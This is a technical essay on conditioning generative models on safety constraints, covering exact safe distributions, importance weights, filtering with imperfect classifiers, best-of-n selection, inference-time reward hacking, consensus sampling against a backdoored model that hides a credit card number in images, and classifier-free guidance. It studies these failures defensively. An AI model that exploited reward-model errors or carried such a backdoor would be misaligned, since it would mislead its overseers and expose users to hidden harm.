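# When conditioning a generative model on safety constraints works, and when strong guidance breaks it

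## The exact safe distribution, importance weights and what "on-distribution" means

A generative model is a computer program that has learned a probability distribution from many examples, such as photographs, paragraphs or robot routes, and can draw new samples from it. The examples usually include content that a developer doesn't want the model to produce. The developer can train the model further, or leave it unchanged and intervene while it generates by discarding unsafe samples, pushing each sampling step toward safer results, forbidding certain words, or shifting the values computed inside the network. These interventions are all attempts at conditioning in the probability theory sense. The developer wants the learned distribution without its unsafe part, and with everything else in its original proportions.

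Attempts to condition a generative model on safety constraints can fail in a way that a safety check does not catch. A sampler pushed hard enough toward satisfying the constraints may produce outputs that pass the check but resemble nothing the model would have produced without that push. Recognising this failure requires a definition of the exact safe distribution and some idea of how hard it is to sample from. Here the base model is the pretrained model before any safety conditioning, p(x) is the probability (or probability density) that it gives to an output x, and P(A) is the probability that one of its outputs falls in a set A. The difficult case is when the exact safe distribution lies so far from p that only a few samples in a large batch from the base model are useful for approximating it.

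### Diffusion models and language models

Most image generators, and many planners for robots, are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the two processes behind them. A forward process gradually adds random noise to a training image until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process, so that it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

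The score function, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, guides each backward step. At each noise level, it gives every noisy image an arrow pointing in the direction in which probability rises fastest. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) writes a backward step as the sum of a term linear in the current image, the score at that image, and fresh noise. This form explains why diffusion models are so easy to steer. Multiplying a density by a factor adds the gradient of the factor's logarithm to the score, so a developer who wants to favour safe images can, in principle, add that gradient as a second arrow.

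Language models instead draw one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, and anyone with access to the model can compute it. Computing the probability of an image under a diffusion model takes much more work, which matters when measuring how far a sampler has strayed.

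### Two exact targets

Suppose first that every output is either safe or unsafe, and call the set of safe ones S. The exact target is the base model restricted to S:

p(x | S) = p(x) / P(S) if x is in S, and 0 otherwise.

This is a hard constraint, one that every output must satisfy. Many other distributions satisfy it, including a useless one that always returns the same harmless sentence. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, choose the restricted base model, which they call the gold model, because it distorts the base model least. They measure distortion by the KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero when q and p agree, and infinite if q puts probability where p puts none. The restricted base model minimizes it because, for any q whose outputs all lie in S, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S))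 − log P(S), and the first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when q is the restricted base model.

The other target suits safety that comes in degrees. Let r(x) be a safety score and λ the guidance strength, a number that sets how hard the score counts. The tilted distribution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(λ r(x)) under the base model, makes the probabilities sum to one. It also has a claim to be the smallest change that does the job. As Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models*, show, among all distributions with a required average score, the one nearest to the base model in KL divergence has this exponential form.

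If r is 1 on safe outputs and 0 on the rest, tilting multiplies the odds of a safe output by exp(λ). The tilted distribution becomes the restricted one only in the limit as λ grows to infinity. If 1% of the base model's outputs are safe, raising that to 99% requires exp(λ) = 9,801, or λ of about 9.2.

From here on, a method is on-distribution if its outputs follow the exact target, and so are as varied and as typical as the base model's own safe outputs. Defining the target does not provide a way to sample from it. Kim and colleagues prove that, under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, there are restricted targets that no efficient token-by-token model can sample from. They construct a base model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a guessed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct guesses. A model that produced exactly the accepted texts, token by token, would reveal along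 the way whether a given puzzle has a solution.

For diffusion models, the correct addition to the score at a noisy image is the gradient of log E[exp(λ r(x₀))], where E averages over all the clean images x₀ that the noisy image might turn into. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a realistic model, so practical methods replace it with something easier to compute.

### What a restriction costs, and what it can let through

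Inside S the ratio of target to base probability is the constant 1/P(S). The KL divergence of the restricted target from the base model is therefore −log P(S). (In the other direction it is infinite whenever the base model has any chance of being unsafe, since the target gives those outputs no probability.)

The simplest sampler for this target is rejection sampling, which draws from the base model until a sample lands in S and returns that sample. It samples from the target exactly and needs 1/P(S) draws on average. Because the target is the base distribution restricted to S, this average equals exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target from the base model.

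Kim and colleagues tested two constraints that are unrelated to safety but involve the same arithmetic. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, wrote 30-token texts that had to contain the word "amazing". About 0.0023 of them did, which means 435 tries per accepted text and a divergence of about 6.1. In the second, GPT-2, an older model, continued short stories with gloomy openings, and a classifier had to rate the last sentence as highly positive. The acceptance rate was 0.005, which means 200 tries and a divergence of 5.3. Everyday safety filtering takes far fewer tries, averaging 1.01 if 99 outputs in 100 are already safe. The number of tries becomes very large only when nearly everything the base model would produce is unsafe. The divergence is the logarithm of that number, so a divergence of 13.8 is only about twice 6.1 but means a million tries.

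Exact conditioning has a guarantee attached. Let U be any set of outputs at all, for instance garbled images, or text in a language that the model has hardly seen. Then

P(U | S) = P(U and S) / P(S) ≤ P(U) / P(S),

because the outputs in both U and S cannot be more probable than those in U. If the base model never produces anything in U, neither does the conditioned one. Strange outputs that the base model has no chance of making cannot come from exact conditioning, however severe the constraint, and their appearance is evidence that a sampler has missed its target.

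Under the same inequality, rare outputs can become more common by a factor of up to 1/P(S), and they gain the full factor if all of U lies inside S. In practice, a classifier, a reward model or a list of rules stands in for safety, and S is whatever this proxy accepts. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful in a way that fools the classifier. If the classifier accepts half of all outputs, the conditioned model produces such outputs once in 50,000 draws. If it accepts one output in 10,000, they make up a tenth of the accepted outputs, even though the sampler is working correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which respects the filter perfectly, will still return undesirable text if the filter misjudges it.

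A similar bound holds for tilting if the score has a maximum. Because the exponential is convex, Z is at least exp(λ × the base model's average score), so tilting multiplies the probability of any event by at most exp(λ × (maximum score − average score)). With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 5, that factor is at most about 148. If the score has no maximum, this bound doesn't apply, but an event with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting.

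### Importance weights and effective sample size

Rejection sampling discards every sample outside S. A tilted target excludes no region, so its samples must be weighted instead. Importance sampling handles both cases. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) describes a procedure that draws N samples from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and gives each an importance weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Dividing every weight by the sum of the weights removes unknown constants such as Z and P(S). The weighted samples then approximate the target. One can use them to compute averages, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight as the output.

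When the base model is the proposal, a restriction gives all safe samples the same importance weight and unsafe samples a weight of zero, while a tilt gives each sample x a weight of exp(λ r(x)).

The effective sample size (ESS) is the usual measure of how many ordinary samples a weighted set is equivalent to. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, point out that the ESS of N samples is N when all the weights are equal, and k when k samples share the weight equally and the rest have none. A restriction produces exactly the second pattern. On average a fraction P(S) of the draws is safe, so the average ESS is P(S) times N. Of a thousand drafts from Gemma, two or three would contain "amazing", so the ESS would be two or three.

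Weight degeneracy means that a few samples carry nearly all the weight and the ESS is close to one. Naesseth and colleagues show it with five samples of a sequence built up over six steps. By the end, the fourth sample has almost all the weight, so the other four contribute almost nothing.

For tilted targets one can work out the loss exactly if the score follows a bell curve. Suppose that, over the base model's outputs, r has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(λr) is then exp(λm + λ²σ²/2), and the average of its square is exp(2λm + 2λ²σ²). In a large batch the ESS fraction approaches the first average squared, divided by the second:

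exp(2λm + λ²σ²) / exp(2λm + 2λ²σ²) = exp(−λ²σ²).

Exponentially tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean from m to m + λσ² without changing its width. The KL divergence is the average of λr − log Z under the tilted distribution, which is λ(m + λσ²) − λm − λ²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/2. It depends only on λσ, the number of standard deviations by which the average score rises.

| λσ | KL divergence | exp(KL) | What 1,000 samples are worth |
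|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 368 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.12 |

Shifting the average output one standard deviation toward safety takes few base-model samples. At three standard deviations, a thousand reweighted base-model samples are equivalent to less than one sample drawn directly from the target distribution. If safety scores follow a bell curve, only about one base-model sample in 740 scores as high as the target's average output.

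The formula can give an ESS below one, but an ESS computed from actual weights cannot be that low. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) counts this among the measure's defects, because the figure still looks acceptable when the samples are nearly worthless. One of the paper's tests matches the table above almost exactly. The target and proposal were bell curves of equal width, up to three standard deviations apart, with batches of 4, 16 and 256 samples. When the samples were used to estimate the target's mean, the computed ESS was too high in every batch, and the overestimate grew as the curves moved apart.

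Long outputs make the loss worse. Agapiou and colleagues find that when an output has d independent parts that each contribute to the weight, the loss for the whole is the loss for one part raised to the power d. If λσ = 1 for the score of one paragraph, then λσ = 3 for the summed scores of nine independent paragraphs, and the effective size of the thousand samples falls from 368 to 0.12. They add that size alone does not cause this. The loss grows because many parts each move the target a little further away, so a score that depends on a few features of an image may lose little even if the image has a million pixels.

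### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that importance sampling generally needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. How precise this estimate is depends on how much the logarithm of the importance weight varies over draws from the target. Its mean over those draws is the KL divergence. If it usually stays within s of that mean, then exp(KL) times a factor of order exp(s) is enough samples, while exp(KL) divided by such a factor is too few. The estimate is sharp when s is small relative to the divergence, as it often is in large systems.

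In the bell-curve case, s is λσ. At λσ = 3, the rule gives 90 samples, give or take a factor of about 20, while the ESS formula gives about 8,100 draws per effective sample. The figures differ because the ESS depends on the average squared weight. In this example, the largest contributions to that average come from scores six standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in a billion draws. Such draws dominate the theoretical variance but are absent from nearly every real batch.

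Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same criticism of variance, using an example in which the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a required sample size of roughly 3,700 based on the divergence and about 2.8 million based on the variance. By either measure, though, the required sample size grows exponentially with the square of the guidance strength. Doubling λσ from 3 to 6 raises exp(KL) from about 90 to about 66 million.

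Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for estimating a small probability. The weight of a typical draw from the target, scaled so that weights average one under the proposal, must become negligible relative to the number of samples. When the proposal is the base model and the target is its restriction to S, that weight is always 1/P(S). The number of samples times P(S), which is the expected count of safe draws, must therefore grow without bound, so 1/P(S) samples are not quite enough. For example, 435 drafts from Gemma have a 37% chance of including no "amazing", and lowering that chance to 1% takes about 2,000 drafts.

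### Far away, off target, off-manifold

Three problems with guidance can occur separately and have different remedies: the target distribution is far from the base model's, the sampler misses its target, or the output is one the base model would hardly ever produce. Discussions of guidance often conflate them.

The distance between the target and the base model depends only on those two distributions. If one output in a million satisfies the constraint, importance weights are useless on any batch of practical size, but rejection sampling still returns exact samples from the target if it runs for long enough. Each sample is an output the base model can produce, and safe outputs keep the same relative frequencies they have under the base model.

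A sampler can miss the target distribution even when every output satisfies the constraint and reads well. Kim and colleagues raised Gemma's acceptance rate by asking for "amazing" in the prompt, then rejected any text without it. The word clustered near the beginning of the surviving texts, whereas in samples from the exact target it was spread fairly evenly. The texts also resembled one another more, and a standard measure of overlap between samples, counted on runs of five words, rose from 0.032 for the exact target to 0.156. When they instead trained the model to approximate the target and filtered its output, the overlap was 0.040 and the acceptance rate was 0.416, or between two and three tries per text. The target was equally far from Gemma in both experiments, so the difference came from the sampler.

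*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a guided diffusion sampler that uses many weighted samples into two parts. One part shrinks as the number of samples grows. The other comes from an imperfect score, a finite number of steps and approximate guidance. It remains even with infinitely many samples, so the samples converge to the wrong distribution.

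An output is off-manifold if it lies in a region where the base model, or its training data, has almost no probability. Under exact conditioning, the bound P(U)/P(S) keeps such outputs rare unless the base model extremely rarely satisfies the constraint. No comparable bound holds for a sampler that adds a strong outside push to the score at every step, because the push can move an image into regions the base model would never sample.

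Degenerate weights mean only that the target distribution is far from the base model. Reweighting cannot produce an off-manifold output, because every member of a weighted batch is an ordinary draw from the base model. Leaving the manifold requires a sampler that moves the samples themselves. With too few samples, pure reweighting errs toward the base model. If λσ = 3, for example, the target is centred 3 standard deviations above the base mean, but the best of ten draws is on average only about 1.5 above it, so whichever draw the weights select will usually be less safe than the target requires. A sampler asked for several outputs will also tend to return the same one repeatedly.

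*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) treats a low ESS as a sign of malfunction, but a high ESS as no guarantee of good behaviour. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal is uniform over a large number of points, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until that point is drawn, all the weights are identical and the ESS is perfect, though the batch has missed more than half of the target's probability. Resampling during generation, which copies heavy samples and drops light ones, can also hide the problem. Elvira and colleagues note that it resets the weights to equality and the computed ESS to N, even if all the remaining samples are copies of a single draw.

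### Measuring departure

For language models, researchers can sometimes estimate the distance between sampler and target directly, since both assign computable probabilities to texts, but most studies use rougher measures. Kim and colleagues made a direct estimate using an identity that splits the divergence between the target and their trained proposal into the error remaining after filtering and the logarithm of the number of tries.

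For images the usual one is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers pass a set of generated images and a set of reference images through a standard image-recognition network, summarise the network's internal features for each set by a mean and a covariance matrix, and compute the distance between two bell curves with those parameters:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better. A major strength of the FID is that it responds to lost variety as well as to poor quality. But it describes a whole set, so a few grotesque images among thousands barely change it, and two different sets get a perfect score if their features have the same mean and covariance.

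Perplexity serves a similar purpose for text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it measures how improbable a passage is under a model. High perplexity under the base model is a decent sign of off-manifold text. Low perplexity is harder to interpret, because typical text is not the most probable text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet that sequence almost never occurs. Similarly, a passage that repeats one phrase can have very low perplexity even though the model would almost never produce it in ordinary sampling. Coherence ratings, from people or from another language model, catch that kind of repetition. But each rating covers only one text, so a sampler that returned the same good paragraph for every request could get full marks.

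All of these measures depend on the choice of reference set. The FID of a safety-conditioned image model will usually be higher if its outputs are compared with the full training set, even for a perfect sampler, because the training set contains unsafe images and the outputs do not. The fair comparison is with the base model's own safe outputs. When P(S) is tiny, these are slow to collect because each one takes 1/P(S) tries on average, which is also why a more efficient sampling method was attractive.

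## Filtering and selecting among a language model's answers

The most direct way to condition a language model on safety is to filter its finished answers without changing how it generates them. In rejection sampling, the base model generates complete answers until a safety classifier accepts one. This samples exactly from the model's distribution over accepted answers, so any failure comes from the classifier accepting unsafe answers or rejecting safe ones.

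### A classifier that misses one unsafe answer in twenty

Suppose a classifier accepts every safe answer but also lets through 5% of unsafe ones. If a fraction u of the base model's answers to some prompt is unsafe, a draw passes with probability 1 − u + 0.05u, and the unsafe fraction of the answers that pass is

0.05u / (1 − u + 0.05u).

| Unsafe before filtering | Average tries | Unsafe after filtering |
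|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 19.6 | 98% |

The classifier divides the odds of an unsafe answer by 20 in every row, from 1:99 to 1:1,980 in the first and from 999:1 to about 50:1 in the last. For every safe answer to the last prompt, the base model writes about 50 unsafe ones that the classifier misses, so a sampler that keeps trying until the classifier accepts an answer will usually return an unsafe one. The missed answers are all in S, the set that the classifier accepts, so their probabilities are also multiplied by 1/P(S).

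Measures of departure from the base model would not detect any of this. Each accepted answer is an ordinary draw from that model, so its perplexity is normal. On the last prompt, restricting the model to truly safe answers would mean a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, but the filtered distribution is only 3.0 away, which is too close to the base model. Getting the unsafe share on this prompt below 1% would require a classifier that misses no more than about one unsafe answer in 99,000. Even the 5% miss rate may be optimistic here, since an attacker who can write a prompt that makes the model misbehave may also be able to ask for answers in a form that the classifier misjudges.

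### Refusing after a few failures

Much of the harm comes from sampling again after each rejection. Suppose the system instead refuses after a fixed number of rejected answers. With a limit of one, the user gets an unsafe answer to the worst prompt 5% of the time, a safe one 0.1% of the time, and otherwise a refusal. The chance of an unsafe answer rises to 14% with a limit of three and 64% with a limit of twenty. On the prompt where 1% of answers are unsafe, three rejections in a row happen less than once in a million requests, so a limit of three would almost never affect ordinary users.

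If filtering is limited to R tries, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the probability that a single draw is unsafe and passes the classifier. The developer chooses R, and so can cap how much filtering multiplies a rare failure. Without a limit, the factor is 1/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a draw passes the classifier, which depends on the prompt.

Refusing lets fewer answers through but doesn't improve them. On the worst prompt, 98% of the answers that get through are still unsafe. A user who sends the same prompt twenty times to a one-try system is back to a 64% chance of getting something unsafe, unless the developer counts tries across requests.

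### Agreement among several models

Some hidden messages in images and some planted security flaws in programs provably cannot be detected by inspection, so no classifier can catch them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing several models instead of using a classifier. Under this method, called consensus sampling, an answer is suspect if only one of the models was at all likely to generate it.

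The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

and refuses after R rejections. Take three models, with s = 2. If their probabilities for an answer are in the ratio 6:7:8, the algorithm accepts it 93% of the time. If one model finds the answer a million times more likely than the other two do, the algorithm accepts it about three times in a million.

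The chance that a given round delivers a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities of that answer among the models. This cannot exceed the average over any chosen s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and all R rounds gives a total risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If each of those models inserts a flaw once in a million answers, the risk over twenty rounds is at most one in 50,000. The bound holds for every set of outputs at once, so nobody has to define or recognise the unsafe ones. Kalai and colleagues also show that a response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20.

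The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes refuses to answer, with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance of acceptance in each round. Z depends on how much the models overlap. If two of three models are safe and those two have an overlap of 0.2, the refusal rate is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 44.

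Overlap is the assumption most likely to fail. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. It shrinks because small differences at each token multiply, which also makes importance weights degenerate on long outputs. Short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, are more promising.

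The method also needs s models that are safe on the given prompt. This is plausible if an attacker has planted a backdoor in one of the models, but less so for jailbreaks, because some prompts that jailbreak one model also work on many others. If all the models produce unsafe answers, the bound provides no useful guarantee.

A small test of consensus sampling used Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images token by token. For each of 30 prompts, two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its image. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never leaked it in the 30 trials, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. The two ordinary sources overlapped completely, and the third was simple to spot because it put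 all its probability on a single image.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) treats the refusals as a defect, although they keep consensus sampling safe when the models disagree. Its variant never refuses, and after R rejections it returns one of the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. The paper reports better robustness and usefulness than the original, but its risk bound gains a term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper calls this term negligible for large R, which is true only if Z is not tiny. If Z is one in a million and R is 20, the fallback supplies nearly every answer, and the bound puts almost no limit on the risk of those answers.

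### Taking the best of n

Often there is no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so the developer uses a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score each answer. Best-of-n sampling draws n complete answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score.

How far this moves the output from the base model depends only on n. Let v be an answer's rank, meaning the fraction of the base model's answers that score lower. For a single draw v is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws its density is n vⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log v is −1/n. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore

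∫ n vⁿ⁻¹ log(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties and repeated answers can only lower this value, so the formula is an upper bound for real text. It gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Selecting from 1,000 candidates therefore moves the model about as far as requiring the word "amazing" moved Gemma.

Best-of-n also cannot make any kind of answer more than n times as common as it is in the base model, because an answer has to be among the n draws to be selected. Garbled text that the model almost never writes therefore stays rare unless n is very large. Quantilizers, which sample at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution, rely on a similar cap.

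Unlike a filter with a limit on tries, best-of-n always returns an answer. On the prompt where 99.9% of answers are unsafe, ten draws include a safe answer only 1% of the time, so best-of-n would nearly always return an unsafe one even with a perfect reward model. With a thousand draws, the chance of including a safe answer rises to 63%.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets the reward model's top score. Best-of-n returns such an answer 0.1% of the time with ten draws, 10% with a thousand, and 56% with 8,192. Raising n increases both the chance that the batch contains a good answer and the chance that a bad one is returned.

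### Coverage and the cost of an imperfect score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this tension into a theory. They compare a sampler with some better distribution π*, and call the difference in average true reward the regret. Two quantities govern how small it can be. One is the reward model's error ε, the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over the base model's answers. The other is coverage, measured by

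C = the average, over answers y drawn from π*, of π*(y) / p(y).

A small C means that the base model already writes the good answers fairly often. If π* is the base model restricted to a safe set S, C is 1/P(S), or 1,000 on the worst prompt above. In general, C is the number of base-model draws per effective sample, so a large C makes importance weights degenerate and also limits what selection can achieve. No algorithm that only samples from the base model and scores the results can guarantee a regret below about ¼√(Cε²).

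For best-of-n the regret is at most, up to constants and a logarithm,

C/n + √(nε²).

The first term falls as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second is the loss from relying on imperfect scores. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so it multiplies the reward model's mean squared error by at most n. Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret that shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the theoretical limit shrinks like ε. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the regret is 0.046 and the limit is 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is real by constructing problems where no choice of n improves on the ε^(2/3) rate and others where the loss does grow like √(nε²).

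The gap nearly closes if the largest value of π*(y)/p(y) is not much bigger than the average value. A hard safety constraint has this property because the ratio is 1/P(S) for every safe answer. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore close to optimal for such a target.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has one setting for computation and another for guidance strength. It aims at the distribution

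p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where r is the reward model's score, β sets how strongly the score counts (smaller is stronger), and c is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, so an answer with an absurdly high score gets only a moderate advantage over one with a good score. An exponential tilt can favour it far more.

The algorithm first draws a batch of answers to estimate c. It then goes through sampled answers one by one, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. With the right β, its regret matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee. But the right β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in advance.

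The experiments used school and university questions in mathematics and chemistry rather than safety prompts, so the true reward was easy to check. Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers per question and tested best-of-n with n up to 8,192. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy with the smallest reward model rose at first and then fell. By n = 8,192, it was lower than the accuracy of a single unselected answer for all four base models in the table below. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model.

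| Base model | Smallest reward model: best-of-n | Smallest reward model: pessimism | Largest reward model: best-of-n | Largest reward model: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

In the table, pessimism prevented the losses from the bad reward model but also reduced the gains from the good one, most visibly with Mistral-7B. The comparison slightly favours pessimism because the figures use its best β, while best-of-n was run at the maximum n. Since these questions have right and wrong answers, the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n would do nearly as well as any other method.

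### Finding the peak

The point at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the reward model, the base model and the prompt. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to locate this point, which they call the hacking threshold. According to their main theorem, which covers best-of-n and several related methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection becomes stricter, whatever the true reward function is.

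This claim is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy rank lies between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.2ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, which falls, rises and falls again, with values of 0.50, 0.49, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.51 for n from 1 to 5. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

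A narrower version of the theorem holds. If the true reward rises with the proxy's ranking up to some point and falls beyond it, the average true reward has at most one peak and no valley as selection increases. People who worry about overoptimisation usually have this pattern in mind, so the theorem's practical conclusion holds in the case that matters most. A decline isn't inevitable, though, because more selection keeps helping if the true reward rises all the way up the proxy's ranking.

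Khalaf and colleagues build a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, on the single peak. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, where the true rewards might come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the n at which the average true reward stops changing, by solving

∫ r*(v) (1 + n log v) vⁿ⁻¹ dv = 0,

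where r*(v) is the true reward at rank v. In the counterexample this equation has two solutions, and one of them is the bottom of the dip, near n = 1.5. Plotting the estimated average for each n from the same data would avoid the mistake.

HedgeTune can also tune two softer methods. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), so λ = 0 gives the base model and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson always picks the highest-scoring answer, but the number of answers it draws is random, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. If scores are uniform, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the exact tilted distribution with the same average score by at most 0.007, so a developer can approximate the tilt closely without computing Z.

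In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to one summarisation prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. Such a small region matters because the best of 14 draws falls in the top 5% about half the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time.

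They then trained small proxy models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate a larger reward model, whose scores were treated as the true reward. The training sets had 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and some sets had a quarter of their labels wrong. Each of the 800 test prompts had 12,600 candidate answers. In some runs the true reward rose and then collapsed, and tuning n or λ recovered the peak. In others the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

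### Adjusting the selection to each prompt

If some prompts call for hard selection and others for caution, using one setting for all of them is a compromise. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the setting for each prompt using the distribution of scores near the top. With scores between 0 and 1, it assumes that the fraction of answers within a distance d of the maximum is roughly d^(1/κ). A larger κ, which the paper calls a heavier tail, means that more answers score close to the maximum.

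The analysis supports caution when κ is large. If many answers score near the top, selecting harder can gain little and mostly adds exposure to the reward model's errors. If high scores are rare, gentle selection will rarely find them, and hard selection is worth the risk. The analysis supports this rule but doesn't prove it, because it compares upper bounds on regret rather than regret itself.

Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the top √n scores and gives each candidate the weight

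(1 + (α − 1)λr)^(1/(α−1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

When α is near 1, this is the exponential tilt, and when α = 2, it is a straight line like the pessimistic weight. Hsu and colleagues tested it with n from 1 to 1,024 on the same three kinds of exam question, using Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B, and on general instructions, using Pythia-1.4B. With weaker reward models, the true reward under best-of-n began to fall before n reached 1,024, while the proxy score kept rising. The pessimistic method avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

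Best-of-Tails did better than both best-of-n and the pessimistic method in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B on competition mathematics with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. In others it only matched the better of the two, behaving like best-of-n for Llama-3-3B on the university questions and like the pessimistic method for Gemma-2-2B on grade-school mathematics.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. More fundamentally, κ is computed only from the proxy scores, so two reward models with identical score distributions get identical treatment, even if one scores its top answers correctly and the other doesn't. In the exam-question tests, the pivot κ₀ was the median κ across prompts, so about half the prompts got the more cautious treatment regardless of how good the reward model was.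 Distinguishing accurate high scores from false ones still requires some answers whose true quality is known, as it does with HedgeTune.

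## Classifier-free guidance in image models at high strength

Filtering and best-of-n choose among finished outputs from the base model. Image generators more often use classifier-free guidance, which adjusts every sampling step and can therefore produce images that the base model never would. Developers use it mainly to make images match their prompts, but they can also use it for safety by making an unwanted concept the negative prompt. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) note in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* that "nudity" is a common negative prompt.

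### The formula and its intended target

An earlier method, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier on noisy images and added its gradient to the score. This raised the suspicion that guidance did well on classifier-based measures of quality simply by fooling classifiers. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one network on labelled images and blanked out the label at random, so that the network learned two scores, one for images with the label or prompt z and one for images in general. If p_t is the distribution of images at noise level t, the sampler follows

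guided score = (1 + w) ∇ log p_t(x | z) − w ∇ log p_t(x).

Here w is the guidance strength. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary sampling with the prompt, and a positive w pushes the image away from what the model would draw without the prompt. Papers on image models often use ω = 1 + w instead, so ω = 1 means no extra push. *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives 5 to 30 as the typical range of ω for text-to-image models.

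By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p_t(z | x), the log-probability that a noisy image x has label z. On clean images, the guided score is therefore exactly the score of

p(x) p(z | x)^(1+w), divided by a constant Z.

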